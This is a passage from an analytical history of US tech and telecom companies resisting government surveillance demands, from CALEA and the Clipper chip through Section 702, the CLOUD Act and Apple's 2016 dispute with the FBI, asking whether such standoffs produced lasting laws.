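In 2024 American officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, had broken into US phone networks. The hackers reached nearly all the major carriers over several years, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*. That November, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency said the hackers had copied some information connected with court-ordered surveillance requests.

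Critics of CALEA saw this as the outcome that the 35 signatories had predicted in 1992. It fits their warning fairly well but does not prove them right. Copying information about surveillance requests is different from getting in through the wiretap equipment, and phone networks would attract foreign spies even without built-in wiretaps. Still, a system that lists the targets of American surveillance in one place is obviously worth attacking.

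In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the FCC ruled that CALEA already obliged carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. The ruling relied on a short section requiring that carrier employees control taps, which was little text to support such a duty. On 20 November 2025 a new Republican majority rescinded the ruling by two votes to one, and the FCC (2025) declared that it had "misconstrued" CALEA. The carriers' trade groups, in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), welcomed the change because they thought the ruling's requirements made networks harder to protect. Gomez (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, argued that the intrusion had shown how few incentives companies have to fix such weaknesses.

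The FCC responded to what Senator Mark Warner called the worst telecom hack in American history with a binding rule, but the rule lasted only ten months, and Congress has not replaced it. In September 2026 Warner and Senator Ted Cruz introduced a bill for voluntary security practices, with an optional certificate for companies that follow them. Some officials blame public apathy for the lack of anything stronger (Starks 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*).

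The CALEA dispute ended in a compromise statute that has lasted, but the public quarrel did not cause it. The FBI had drafted a version before the companies objected, and their objections narrowed the law and delayed it by perhaps two years. The House Judiciary Committee described the final rule on untappable services as "the exact opposite" of the original one. The companies also lost less control over the text by going public than Culpepper's work on business power would suggest, perhaps because few voters cared about telephone switches.

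### How the Clipper chip worked

Many more people cared about the Clipper chip, which the White House announced on 16 April 1993. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and designs codes for the government, had developed an encryption method called Skipjack and put it in a chip for secure telephones. Skipjack used 80-bit keys, so an eavesdropper would have to try about 16 million times as many keys as for the 56-bit standard that banks used. In return for this stronger protection, users had to let officials hold a spare key. This arrangement, called **key escrow**, was an early form of **exceptional access**, a built-in way for the state to read encrypted data.

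1. At the factory, each chip received a serial number and its own permanent 80-bit key. Officials divided this key into two parts and gave one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the other to an office in the Treasury. Each part was an 80-bit string that looked random, and only combining the two, bit by bit, gave the real key. One agency alone therefore learned nothing.

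2. When two people made a secure call, their phones agreed on a new key for that call.

3. The caller's chip then made a 128-bit string called the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF). It contained the call key, locked with the chip's permanent key, plus the serial number and a 16-bit checksum for detecting tampering. The chip encrypted all of this again with a "family key" that every Clipper chip shared.

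4. The receiving chip opened the LEAF with the family key and tested the checksum. If the checksum was wrong, the chip refused to decrypt the call.

5. Police with a court order recorded the call, opened the LEAF with the family key and read the serial number. They took this number to the two agencies, which released their parts of the permanent key. The police could then unlock the call key and listen.

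Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to keep the encryption while disabling the spare key. AT&T also made the Clipper phone. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) describes his experiments with a prototype computer card that used the same escrow system. The receiving chip did not have the caller's permanent key, so it could not check whether the locked call key inside the LEAF was real. It could test only the checksum, and a 16-bit checksum has just 65,536 possible values.

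A cheat could feed random 128-bit strings to his own card until it accepted one. This would take 65,536 attempts on average, or around 42 minutes at about 38 milliseconds each. The recipient's chip would accept the fake LEAF and the message would still have full Skipjack encryption, but police who opened the LEAF would find nonsense. Two people who both wanted to cheat had quicker methods.

The flaw did not help anyone eavesdrop on honest users. AT&T argued that it mattered less for phones than for stored files and email, since users could not reach the LEAF on a Clipper phone and few callers would wait 42 minutes. In its reply to Blaze, NIST (1994) insisted that the "basic design objective for key escrow technology was met". NIST was right that a careless criminal would still be caught. But the government was offering strong encryption in return for access, and Blaze had shown that people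 could use the encryption while denying the government that access.

### Why almost nobody bought it

The chip was unpopular before Blaze's result. Skipjack was secret, so independent experts could not examine it properly. Clipper needed special hardware, while anyone could download free software such as PGP, released in 1991, which had no spare key. Foreign customers had no reason to buy a phone whose calls the US government could decrypt. The executive branch held both parts of the key and wrote its own procedures for releasing them, so a later administration could have loosened those procedures without asking Congress.

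NIST received about 300 public comments on the proposal, nearly all hostile, but adopted it as a voluntary federal standard in February 1994. In a Time/CNN poll the next month, 80% of Americans opposed the chip after interviewers described it. Many companies suspected that the standard would become compulsory through government purchasing or export licences. The government bought thousands of the phones to get the market started, but few other customers bought them.

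In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore wrote to Representative Maria Cantwell, who had introduced a bill to free encryption exports, and offered to consider other forms of escrow for computers. She dropped her proposal. The Clipper chip had been abandoned by the time new plans in 1995 and 1996 moved the spare keys to private companies and renamed escrow "key recovery". Software firms disliked those plans too.

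No statute followed, and none was needed, because the government had never asked Congress to make the Clipper chip compulsory. The companies got what they wanted when the government dropped its demand, which it probably did more because almost nobody bought the product than because of the public dispute. But nobody's legal position changed, and the FBI asked for access to encrypted data again in 1997 and many times since, including in its dispute with Apple over a locked iPhone.

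### Export controls and the bills that failed

Export rules gave the government more influence than Clipper did. American law treated encryption as a weapon, and a company needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. From 1992, mass-market software could get quick approval if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. There are about 1.1 trillion possible keys of that length, but in August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, found one in eight days using spare time on his institute's computers. Netscape, whose browser many people used to shop online, had to maintain a weak version for foreigners and a strong one for Americans. Other firms shipped only the weak version to save trouble, so the limit affected Americans too.

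Members of Congress introduced several rival bills between 1996 and 1999. Some would have freed exports and others would have entrenched the government's policy.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would have done | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-CODE (1996, 1997) | Senator Conrad Burns | Freed most exports and barred compulsory key escrow | A Senate committee chose the Secure Public Networks Act instead |
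| Secure Public Networks Act (1997) | Senators Bob Kerrey and John McCain | Rewarded key recovery and allowed exports up to 56 bits | Approved in committee, no vote in the full Senate |
| SAFE (1996, 1997, 1999) | Representative Bob Goodlatte | Freed most exports and protected Americans' right to use any encryption | Five House committees approved conflicting versions, no vote in the full House |

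SAFE failed even though more than half the House co-sponsored it. Encryption concerned trade, crime, defence and intelligence, so five committees had jurisdiction over the bill. In September 1997 the House Intelligence Committee approved a version that did nearly the opposite of the original, banning the sale in the United States of encryption that the police could not read. Leaders could not combine this with the commercial committees' versions. The Clinton administration opposed the original bill throughout. In 1994 the FBI had the president's support and could satisfy its opponents with exemptions and money. SAFE's supporters had neither advantage, and the lobbying study by Baumgartner and colleagues suggests that the president's opposition alone would have made their chances poor. The FBI could not get its preferred law either, so the existing regulations stayed in place.

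### Bernstein and the new rules

Opponents of the controls also went to court. Most plaintiffs were individuals, so their cases fall outside the definition of a standoff, but they put pressure on the same rules. The State Department had let an engineer, Philip Karn, export a book containing encryption code, but not a floppy disk containing the same code. Karn sued and lost in 1996.

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, and officials told him he needed a licence to publish it. He sued in 1995 with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, arguing that code is speech and that the licence was therefore censorship. A district judge agreed with him in 1996, and an appeals panel upheld her ruling by two votes to one in May 1999. That September the appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could hear the case, but the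 government changed the rules before they decided it. The only lasting appeals ruling came from another circuit in April 2000, in a case brought by a law professor, Peter Junger. It recognised code as protected speech but did not strike down the export controls.

The government had been loosening the rules in stages. In late 1996 it moved most encryption from the State Department's list of weapons to the Commerce Department and let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery. In July 1998 the EFF built a machine for under $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours. Two months later the White House dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products and allowed stronger ones for banks and some other industries. On 16 September 1999 it announced plans to abandon most of the remaining limits. Under rules issued in January 2000, companies could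 sell retail encryption of any strength to almost every country after a single technical review. People could also post their source code online if they notified the government, which resolved much of Bernstein's complaint.

It is hard to tell which kind of pressure mattered most. SAFE was ready for a House vote in the autumn of 1999, and the administration may have preferred writing its own rules to having Congress write them. It also risked losing the Bernstein case. That summer, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries, so the controls were hurting American firms without keeping encryption from foreigners. Gore was also running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support. The public campaign probably helped by keeping officials' attention on these issues, but cheap foreign encryption would eventually have undermined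 the policy without it.

The companies therefore got nearly everything they wanted without a statute. Their victory was weak in principle, because the Commerce Department could have restored the limits by changing its own regulations. It never has, and after more than 26 years browsers, banks and phone makers all depend on strong encryption that they can sell abroad. Patashnik's work on lasting reforms would predict that the change lasted.

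## Phone records, secret orders and the Snowden leaks, 2001–2024

By 2000 American companies could sell encryption that the government could not break. But most emails were still stored in readable form on companies' servers, and phone companies kept a record of every call. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government wanted both the emails and the call records. It usually asked in secret, and companies that objected had to do so in secret too. Three of these refusals later became public. They were not public standoffs at the time, but they make a useful comparison with the open disputes that followed Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013.

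### Qwest and Yahoo

Soon after the September 11 attacks, the NSA began collecting records of who Americans called, when and for how long. Several large carriers reportedly cooperated, but Qwest, which had 15 million customers, did not. Its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, said through a lawyer that the government had asked for the records in autumn 2001 without a warrant or approval from the special surveillance court (The Washington Times, 2006). Nacchio concluded that handing them over would break federal privacy law. Talks continued until his successor ended them in 2004, according to CBS News.

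The public learned of this only in May 2006, when USA Today revealed the programme. By then prosecutors had charged Nacchio with insider trading. According to ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO*, Nacchio dated a refusal to 27 February 2001 in court papers, more than six months before the attacks, and alleged that the NSA had punished Qwest by denying it contracts. The two dates are hard to reconcile unless there were two requests. Nacchio also had a motive to bring up lost contracts, since they would help explain his optimism about Qwest's finances while he was selling its shares. A jury convicted him in 2007, and nobody has proved that the NSA retaliated.

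Qwest's refusal kept its records from the NSA, but no court ruled on the programme, which continued with the other carriers. Whenever a Qwest customer called someone on a cooperating network, the NSA presumably got the record from that network.

In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, a temporary law that let officials order American companies to help collect the communications of people believed to be abroad, without a warrant for each person. Yahoo refused its first orders and challenged them in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which meets in secret. The court ordered Yahoo to comply and would not suspend the order during an appeal.

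The government then asked for a fine of $250,000 a day, doubling every week, according to DW's *US threatened Yahoo fines on emails* (2014). After twelve weeks the total would have passed $7 billion, roughly Yahoo's revenue for 2008. Yahoo began handing over data under threat of contempt and lost its appeal on 22 August 2008, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*.

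The review court held that the Constitution did not require a warrant for this kind of foreign intelligence work. It accepted the government's assurance that it kept no database of Americans' incidentally collected messages, because there was "no evidence to the contrary". Yahoo had no way to find such evidence. ZwillGen, the law firm that represented Yahoo, later complained of an "information disparity", since only the government knew how the surveillance worked in practice.

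The court published its opinion in January 2009 without Yahoo's name, and the government released most of the case documents on 11 September 2014, according to ODNI (2014), the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. In the meantime, with the court's permission, the government showed case documents to other technology companies to persuade them to comply, according to the ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*. Yahoo could not tell its own customers that it had fought the government.

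### The 2008 law and immunity for phone companies

The Protect America Act of 2007 followed a press disclosure and a court ruling, not a company's refusal. In December 2005 the New York Times revealed that the NSA had been intercepting Americans' international calls and emails without warrants. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 generally required a court order for each target, but President Bush claimed a constitutional power to bypass it. The administration then took the programme to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approved it in January 2007 but in May insisted on approving each target itself. Officials told Congress that this left an "intelligence gap", according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). Congress then passed the Act, which was set to expire after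 180 days.

The story also led customers and interest groups to file dozens of lawsuits against phone companies for helping the NSA. The Director of National Intelligence argued that companies that had helped after the attacks "must be protected from liability", and the Senate Intelligence Committee backed a narrow form of immunity. Supporters said companies would not cooperate in future if helping got them sued. Opponents said privacy laws carry penalties so that companies will refuse illegal requests, even from the White House.

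Liu (2008), in *Retroactive Immunity Provided by the FISA Amendments Act of 2008*, explains how the immunity works. The Attorney General certifies to the court hearing a lawsuit either that the company gave no help, or that it helped with the warrantless programme between September 2001 and January 2007 and had written assurances that the programme was lawful and authorised by the president. If "substantial evidence" supports the certificate, the judge must dismiss the case without deciding whether the surveillance was legal.

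Three senators tried and failed to change this. Arlen Specter's amendment would have let a lawsuit continue if the judge found the surveillance unconstitutional. Sheldon Whitehouse wanted proof that the company had reasonably believed it was acting legally, and Jeff Bingaman wanted to wait for an official investigation of the programme. The House had removed immunity from its own bill in March 2008, but it accepted a version of immunity in June when it passed the FISA Amendments Act by 293 to 129. The Senate rejected an amendment to strike out immunity by 66 to 32 and passed the bill by 69 to 28. Senator Russ Feingold said the bill was "not a compromise; it is a capitulation", according to the Congressional Record's *FISA Amendments Act of 2008* (2008). A federal judge dismissed the lawsuits the next year.

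President Bush signed the Act on 10 July 2008, and the same day Garre (2008), the government's acting chief advocate, wrote about it to the judges hearing Yahoo's appeal. The Act settled in the government's favour most of what Yahoo was contesting. Presumably few of the members of Congress who voted on it knew that a company had refused to comply with the government's demands.

### How Section 702 works

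Section 702 was the core of the 2008 Act and replaced the expired temporary power. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the FISC their procedures for choosing foreign targets and for storing and searching what they collect. The court reviews those procedures and can approve them for up to a year. It does not review the individual targets, who numbered about 268,000 in 2023 by the government's count.

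The government then sends orders, called directives, to "electronic communication service providers", such as phone companies and email services. A provider can challenge a directive in the FISC, as Yahoo did under the earlier law. If the provider loses and still refuses to comply, the court can hold it in contempt.

Section 702 surveillance must target foreigners abroad, but many of them write to Americans, so the agencies also collect Americans' messages without a warrant. The FBI can search the stored messages for an American's name or email address. Critics have long wanted the FBI to need a warrant for those searches. Section 702 has always had an expiration date, and Congress renewed it in 2012 and in January 2018, when it added some limits on FBI searches.

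### Snowden, Lavabit and the right to publish numbers

On 5 June 2013 the Guardian published a secret court order requiring Verizon to give the NSA "all call detail records" from its systems every day, as the House Judiciary Committee later described it. The government relied on Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. In 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had accepted that everybody's phone records were relevant. The day after the Verizon story, the Guardian and the Washington Post described PRISM, the NSA's collection of messages from Google, Facebook, Yahoo and other internet companies under Section 702. The source was Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

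Early reports suggested that the NSA could directly access the companies' servers. The companies denied this but had little to back up the denial, because secrecy rules barred them from publishing how many orders they had received. On 18 June Google asked the FISC for permission to publish its numbers, and Microsoft did the same the next day. Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn joined them in September. These suits were standoffs in the full sense, but over a fairly small question, because the companies were asking to talk about the orders while continuing to obey them.

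The companies dropped their suits in January 2014 under a settlement with the Justice Department. It let them report how many orders they received every six months, either by type in bands of 1,000 or as one combined total in bands of 250. Twitter wanted to publish exact numbers and sued on its own that October. It lost, and in January 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal.

Lavabit, a small encrypted email service in Texas with about 400,000 users, went further than the big companies in refusing government demands. Investigators wanted data about a single account, which turned out to be Snowden's. When Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, resisted, they demanded the private keys that protected every customer's traffic. Levison first delivered the keys as 11 pages of tiny print. A judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied them in usable form, which he did after two days. On 8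 August 2013 he closed the service, while a court order still prevented him from explaining why.

The closure was famous for a while, but it did not settle whether the government may demand a master key to reach one customer. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in April 2014 without deciding that question, because Levison had not raised his main arguments in the lower court.

In December 2013 eight companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Facebook, formed a coalition called Reform Government Surveillance. It called on governments to stop collecting data in bulk, submit to independent courts and let companies publish the number of demands they receive.

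### The USA FREEDOM Act

Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Jim Sensenbrenner introduced the USA FREEDOM Act in October 2013. The House passed a version in May 2014 by 303 to 121. The coalition had withdrawn its support the day before, because late changes had loosened the definition meant to prevent bulk collection. A stronger Senate version won 58 votes that November, two short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster.

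Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015. On 7 May the federal appeals court in New York ruled that the section had never authorised the phone programme, because Congress could not have meant "relevant" to cover every call in the country. A federal privacy watchdog, the PCLOB, had reached the same conclusion in 2014. The court left the programme running for the moment because Congress was about to decide its future.

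The House passed a new version of the bill on 13 May by 338 to 88. Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, wanted to renew Section 215 unchanged, but he lacked the 60 votes that a renewal also needed. After the ruling, renewing the same wording might not have saved the programme anyway. The power lapsed on 1 June, and Congress enacted the bill a day later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Amendments to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA)* (2016). The Senate vote was 67 to 32.

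ZwillGen's *USA FREEDOM Act Signed Into Law* (2015) summarises the main changes. The Act banned bulk collection under Section 215, under a separate power to log calls and internet connections, and through national security letters, which are FBI demands that need no judge. Officials had to name a "specific selection term", such as a phone number. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could request those within two steps of a court-approved number. The Act also entitled companies to payment for their help and protected them from lawsuits over it.

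The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 also wrote into law companies' right to publish how many national security orders they received, with the option of a yearly total in bands of 100. The government had already conceded the main point in the 2014 settlement, so the statute mostly made the concession harder to withdraw.

### The leak and the companies

The leak probably did much more than the companies to bring about the 2015 Act. In July 2013, seven weeks after the first story and before the coalition existed, the House came within 12 votes of defunding the phone programme. Phone companies, not coalition members, held the phone records, and according to an opinion the FISC released in 2013, none of them had ever challenged a bulk order. One did in January 2014 and lost.

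The leak also made the New York ruling possible. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had thrown out a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had collected their communications. The American Civil Liberties Union could sue over phone records after June because it was a Verizon customer and the leaked order named Verizon.

The internet companies' complaint was about PRISM, but the 2015 Act left Section 702, the legal basis for PRISM, almost untouched. If their pressure had driven the law, it would probably have done more to change the programme that was embarrassing them. Their influence is clearest in the reporting rules. They probably also helped by giving business-minded members of Congress a commercial reason to vote for the bill, since foreign customers were worried about American services.

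Most of the ideas were older than the leak or came from the government. In 2005 the Senate had passed a bill requiring a factual link between the records and a suspected foreign agent, but the final law weakened that requirement. In early 2014 President Obama proposed that phone companies keep the records. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows. It also fits what Baumgartner and colleagues found about the White House, since by 2015 the president was no longer defending the existing policy.

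The sunset was the other important condition. In 2015, supporters of Section 215 had to find 60 votes by a fixed date or lose the power altogether, while defenders of Section 702 could wait because it did not expire until the end of 2017.

### What was left after 2020

In 2018 the NSA deleted about three years of records from the replacement phone programme after finding that companies had sent it some that it had no authority to receive. It stopped using the programme in early 2019. The Section 215 power lapsed on 15 March 2020, just under five years after the Act became law. The House and the Senate each voted to renew it that spring, but in different versions, and House leaders called off the final vote after President Trump threatened a veto. Congress did not revive the power when it rewrote other parts of FISA in 2024.

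This complicates the five-year test slightly, because part of the ban on bulk collection was in the section that lapsed. But the 1998 wording that returned is narrower. It covers only carriers, hotels, storage firms and car-rental firms, and requires specific facts suggesting that the records concern a foreign agent. The bans on the other two routes and the reporting rules have no expiry date. Bulk collection of phone records under FISA was still illegal in June 2020, so the Act counts as a lasting statute.

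### A provider wins, and Congress widens the definition

In 2022 the FISC ruled for a company that had objected to a Section 702 directive on the grounds that it was not an "electronic communication service provider". The court went through the company's services one by one and agreed, according to ZwillGen (2023), and the review court upheld the ruling in 2023. The published opinions redact the company's name and business. A report on the website of NCJA, a criminal justice association, cited sources who said the company ran a data centre, which houses other companies' computers and does not itself let users send messages.

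The House Intelligence Committee tried to overrule the courts in December 2023, but House leaders pulled its bill before a vote. The committee tried again in April 2024, when Section 702 was about to expire, and on 12 April the House added a new definition to the renewal bill, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA). The old definition covered a company outside the listed categories only if it was a communication provider with access to the messages themselves. The new one covered any service provider with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications. It exempted hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants.

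In the Congressional Record (2024), the Senate Intelligence Committee called this a "technical modification" to close a gap that arose after the litigation. EFF, a digital-rights group, argued that the wording could reach almost anyone with access to a router or server. EFF had the better reading of the text, since the listed exemptions would be pointless if the definition were as narrow as its supporters implied.

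The Justice Department promised to use the definition only for the kind of provider in the court case. The promise did not bind later administrations, and the public could not check whether the department was keeping it while the kind of provider remained secret. Privacy groups wrote a letter, posted on the Brennan Center's website, asking the government to reveal it. Senator Mark Warner said he would get the wording narrowed later, but no such change had become law when Section 702 next came up for renewal.

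On the same day in April, the House voted 212 to 212 on an amendment to require a warrant before officials searched Section 702 data for an American's communications, with exceptions for emergencies. The amendment failed because of the tie, with 128 Republicans and 84 Democrats voting for it. The Biden administration had lobbied hard against it, and Speaker Mike Johnson voted no.

RISAA included a few concessions to critics. It banned "abouts" collection, in which the NSA gathered messages that merely mentioned a target, and tightened the rules for FBI searches. It also renewed Section 702 for only two years, the shortest extension Congress had ever given it in a renewal law, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *After a bruising battle, FISA Section 702 lives On*. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA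 Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), but existing court orders let collection continue until March 2027.

### Secret and public refusals compared

| | FISA Amendments Act (2008) | USA FREEDOM Act (2015) | RISAA's provider definition (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a statute follow a company's resistance? | Yes, but Yahoo's was secret | Yes | Yes, but the provider's was secret |
| On whose terms? | The government's, with immunity for companies that had cooperated | A compromise that the White House supported | The government's |
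| Did it last five years? | Yes; Section 702 lapsed after almost 18 | Yes, although the Section 215 power lapsed | Too early to say; it lapsed after two years and Congress could restore it |
| Did a public company dispute cause it? | No; a press leak and a FISC ruling did | Only in small part; the leak, the sunset and a court ruling mattered more | No; the secret ruling did |

Going public made little difference to whether a company won its dispute. Qwest and the data-centre company won in secret, while Lavabit lost in public. Yahoo lost its secret case against the surveillance and got a partial settlement in its public dispute over reporting.

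Of the three Acts, only the 2015 Act was mainly intended to restrict an agency, and it followed two years of public argument. In 2008 and 2024, the government could tell legislators about a gap in its powers, while the companies that had objected to those powers could not respond under their own names. The link between a company's refusal and a statute is clearest in 2024, because the committee that backed the new definition cited the litigation as the reason for it. Congress had reacted in the same way to the 1970 wiretap ruling.

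## Microsoft's Irish emails and Apple's locked iPhone, 2013–2020

After the wiretap ruling of 1970 and the secret ruling of 2022, Congress changed the law so that the next company to object would lose. Something similar happened after Microsoft refused in 2013 to hand over emails it kept in Ireland. Microsoft won on appeal in 2016, and less than two years later Congress passed a law giving the government the power the court had denied it.

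Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI open a terrorist's iPhone was much more famous, but no statute followed it. The two disputes overlapped, and both set a company against the Justice Department over how much it must do to help carry out a search warrant. These similarities make it easier than in most cases to see why only one standoff led to a law.

### A warrant for emails in Dublin

In December 2013 federal agents investigating drug trafficking obtained a warrant for everything in one Microsoft customer's email account. They relied on the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which lets the government demand stored emails if a judge finds probable cause. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States, but the emails were in its data centre in Dublin. Microsoft did not deny that its staff could open them from an American computer, but it argued that Congress had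 never given these warrants force abroad.

Two judges in New York ruled against Microsoft. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Microsoft Corporation* (2018), Microsoft and the government then jointly asked for a ruling that Microsoft was in contempt, which allowed the company to appeal. In July 2016 the appeals court ruled for Microsoft because American laws do not apply outside the country unless Congress says otherwise, and Congress had not done so in the 1986 Act. One of the three judges, Gerard Lynch, agreed with the result but urged Congress to revise the law.

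The ruling bound federal courts in only three states. In early 2017 a magistrate judge in Philadelphia declined to follow it and ordered Google to produce emails it stored abroad. Whether a company had to hand over such emails could therefore depend on where agents applied for the warrant.

The Justice Department went to the Supreme Court and to Congress at the same time. At a House hearing in June 2017, officials called the ruling a "tremendous problem" and proposed a bill to reverse it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* (2018). They said they only wanted to return to the time before the case, "when providers routinely complied". When the Supreme Court heard the case on 27 February 2018, two justices asked whether it should leave the matter to Congress, where a bill had been introduced three weeks earlier.

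### What the CLOUD Act requires

That bill became the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act. Its main provision requires providers to preserve or hand over any data covered by the 1986 Act that is in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever in the world it is stored.

Under the U.S. Congress' *CLOUD Act* (2018), a company that objects to a warrant has 14 days to ask a judge to cancel or change it. The company must reasonably believe that the customer is neither American nor living in the United States, and that complying would create a material risk of breaking a foreign country's law. The judge can cancel the warrant only if complying would actually break that law and "the interests of justice" favour cancelling it. The Act lists eight factors for that decision, including the likely penalties abroad, the customer's links to the United States, and whether the agents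 could get the information in time another way. While the judge decides, the company must preserve the data but usually doesn't have to hand it over.

This right applies only if the foreign country has a data-sharing agreement with the United States. No country had one in March 2018, so Microsoft could not have used the right to protect the emails in Dublin. Without an agreement, a company can still invoke older judge-made principles about respecting foreign law, but these are much vaguer.

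The agreements are the other half of the Act, and they mostly help foreign police. Suppose detectives in London wanted a murder suspect's emails from an American provider. Before the Act, American law barred the provider from giving them the contents directly. The detectives had to send a request to the US government and wait for an American judge to approve it, which often took months. Under an agreement, they can send a British order straight to the provider. The Act removes the American ban on complying, but any duty to comply comes from British law.

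The Attorney General, with the Secretary of State's agreement, must certify that the other country's law protects privacy and civil liberties. No court can review the certificate. Congress then has 180 days to block the agreement by joint resolution, which the president can veto. The foreign government may not target Americans or anyone in the United States. Each order must concern a serious crime, name a specific person or account, and rest on "articulable and credible facts". A judge or another independent authority must be able to review the order. The Attorney General must review each certificate every five years.

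Two U.S. agreements have taken effect, one with Britain (signed in October 2019, in force since October 2022) and one with Australia (signed in December 2021, in force since January 2024). Congress blocked neither. In late 2024 the Justice Department told Congress that Britain had sent American providers more than 20,000 requests in two years, nearly all of them for wiretaps, while American agencies had sent British providers 63.

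### How the Act passed

The bill drew on ideas from both sides. Senators Orrin Hatch and Chris Coons had proposed limits on warrants for data abroad since 2014, with Microsoft's support. The idea of agreements came from talks with Britain that had become public by February 2016. In *Data Privacy*, Hatch (2018) told the Senate that the new bill combined his earlier proposal with the framework from those talks. The sentence about data stored anywhere in the world came from the Justice Department.

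The companies' main contribution to the CLOUD Act was the right to object. Drafts from both the Obama and Trump administrations had lacked it, and a law journal note, *Congress Enacts the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act* (2018), describes it as a late addition. On 6 February 2018, Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Oath (2018) wrote to the sponsors in support of what they called a "compromise proposal", saying they preferred "dialogue and legislation - not litigation". Microsoft had been asking Congress for a new law for years, and it signed the letter three weeks before its own Supreme Court argument.

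Police and prosecutors also backed the bill. The attorneys general of 36 states urged Congress to pass it, according to the New Mexico Attorney General's *AG Balderas & Bipartisan Coalition of Attorneys General Urge Congress to Pass the CLOUD Act* (2018). President Trump told the British prime minister, Theresa May, that passing it was "vital", according to her office, in an agency report on the South African news site TechCentral.

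Civil-liberties groups objected that the CLOUD Act would let foreign governments wiretap people on American soil under looser rules than American police must follow, and that nobody in the US government would check individual orders. The agreements allowing this would take effect unless Congress acted to stop them, whereas treaties on police cooperation need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. The groups also wanted a clear rule that the government always needs a warrant to read emails, including those more than 180 days old. Congress extended its time to review an agreement from 90 days to 180 but did not add the warrant rule.

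The House had passed the warrant rule 419 to 0 in a separate bill in 2016, but that bill died in the Senate. In *CLOUD Act and law enforcement access to digital evidence* (Major Cities Chiefs Association, 2018), law-enforcement groups asked the Senate to keep the CLOUD Act separate from any wider update of email privacy law. The CLOUD Act, which both the companies and the Justice Department wanted, therefore passed without the warrant rule.

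Congress passed the CLOUD Act as the last 32 pages of a 2,232-page, $1.3 trillion spending bill, which President Trump signed on 23 March 2018, less than seven weeks after Hatch announced the proposal. No committee held a hearing on the Act itself or reviewed its text, according to the National Security Archive (2018), a research group at George Washington University, although both Judiciary Committees had held hearings on the subject in 2017. The government got a new warrant for the Dublin emails, and on 17 April the Supreme Court dismissed the case because there was nothing left to decide. Microsoft did not oppose the dismissal, on condition that the Court also vacated the early rulings against it.

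A statute followed this standoff, and its main duty is still in force more than eight years later. It was a compromise that favoured the government. The Justice Department got everything it had asked for on warrants, while the companies got a right to object that very few of them could use at first.

The dispute also caused at least the half of the law about American warrants. Before Microsoft objected, providers had routinely complied, so the government had no reason to ask for a new law. Hatch mentioned the case when announcing the bill, and the text settles the point in dispute. The other half probably would have come up anyway, because Britain wanted it. The ruling mattered more than the publicity, because the Justice Department would have had no need for a new law if Microsoft had complained in newspaper advertisements while handing over the emails.

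### What the FBI asked Apple to build

On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI seized Farook's work phone, an iPhone 5c, but could not open it without his passcode. Someone had to type each guess by hand, the software forced longer and longer waits between guesses, and it might erase the phone's data after ten wrong ones. Apple had designed the software so that even Apple could not read the data.

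On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to help. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) required Apple to provide a way of doing three things:

1. disable the automatic erasure;
2. let the FBI submit guesses electronically, through a cable or a wireless connection;
3. remove any delay between guesses that the software added on purpose.

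Each guess took this kind of phone about 80 milliseconds to process. With the three protections gone, the FBI could try all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in about 13 minutes, and all one million six-digit ones in less than a day. The FBI could not write the software itself, because an iPhone runs only system software digitally signed by Apple.

The order required that the software work only on Farook's phone, by checking its unique identifier. Apple could keep the phone at its own premises while the FBI sent passcode guesses remotely. Apple could also propose another method, and it had five business days to object.

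Apple objected the same day in an open letter, *A Message to Our Customers* (2016), which called the software a "backdoor" and compared it to a master key for hundreds of millions of locks. This somewhat overstated the technical danger. If someone had stolen the software and changed the identifier, Apple's signature would have become invalid and other phones would have refused to run it. The letter's argument about precedent was stronger. If a court could order this for one phone, it could order it for every phone the police seized, and the Justice Department was already pursuing about a dozen similar requests.

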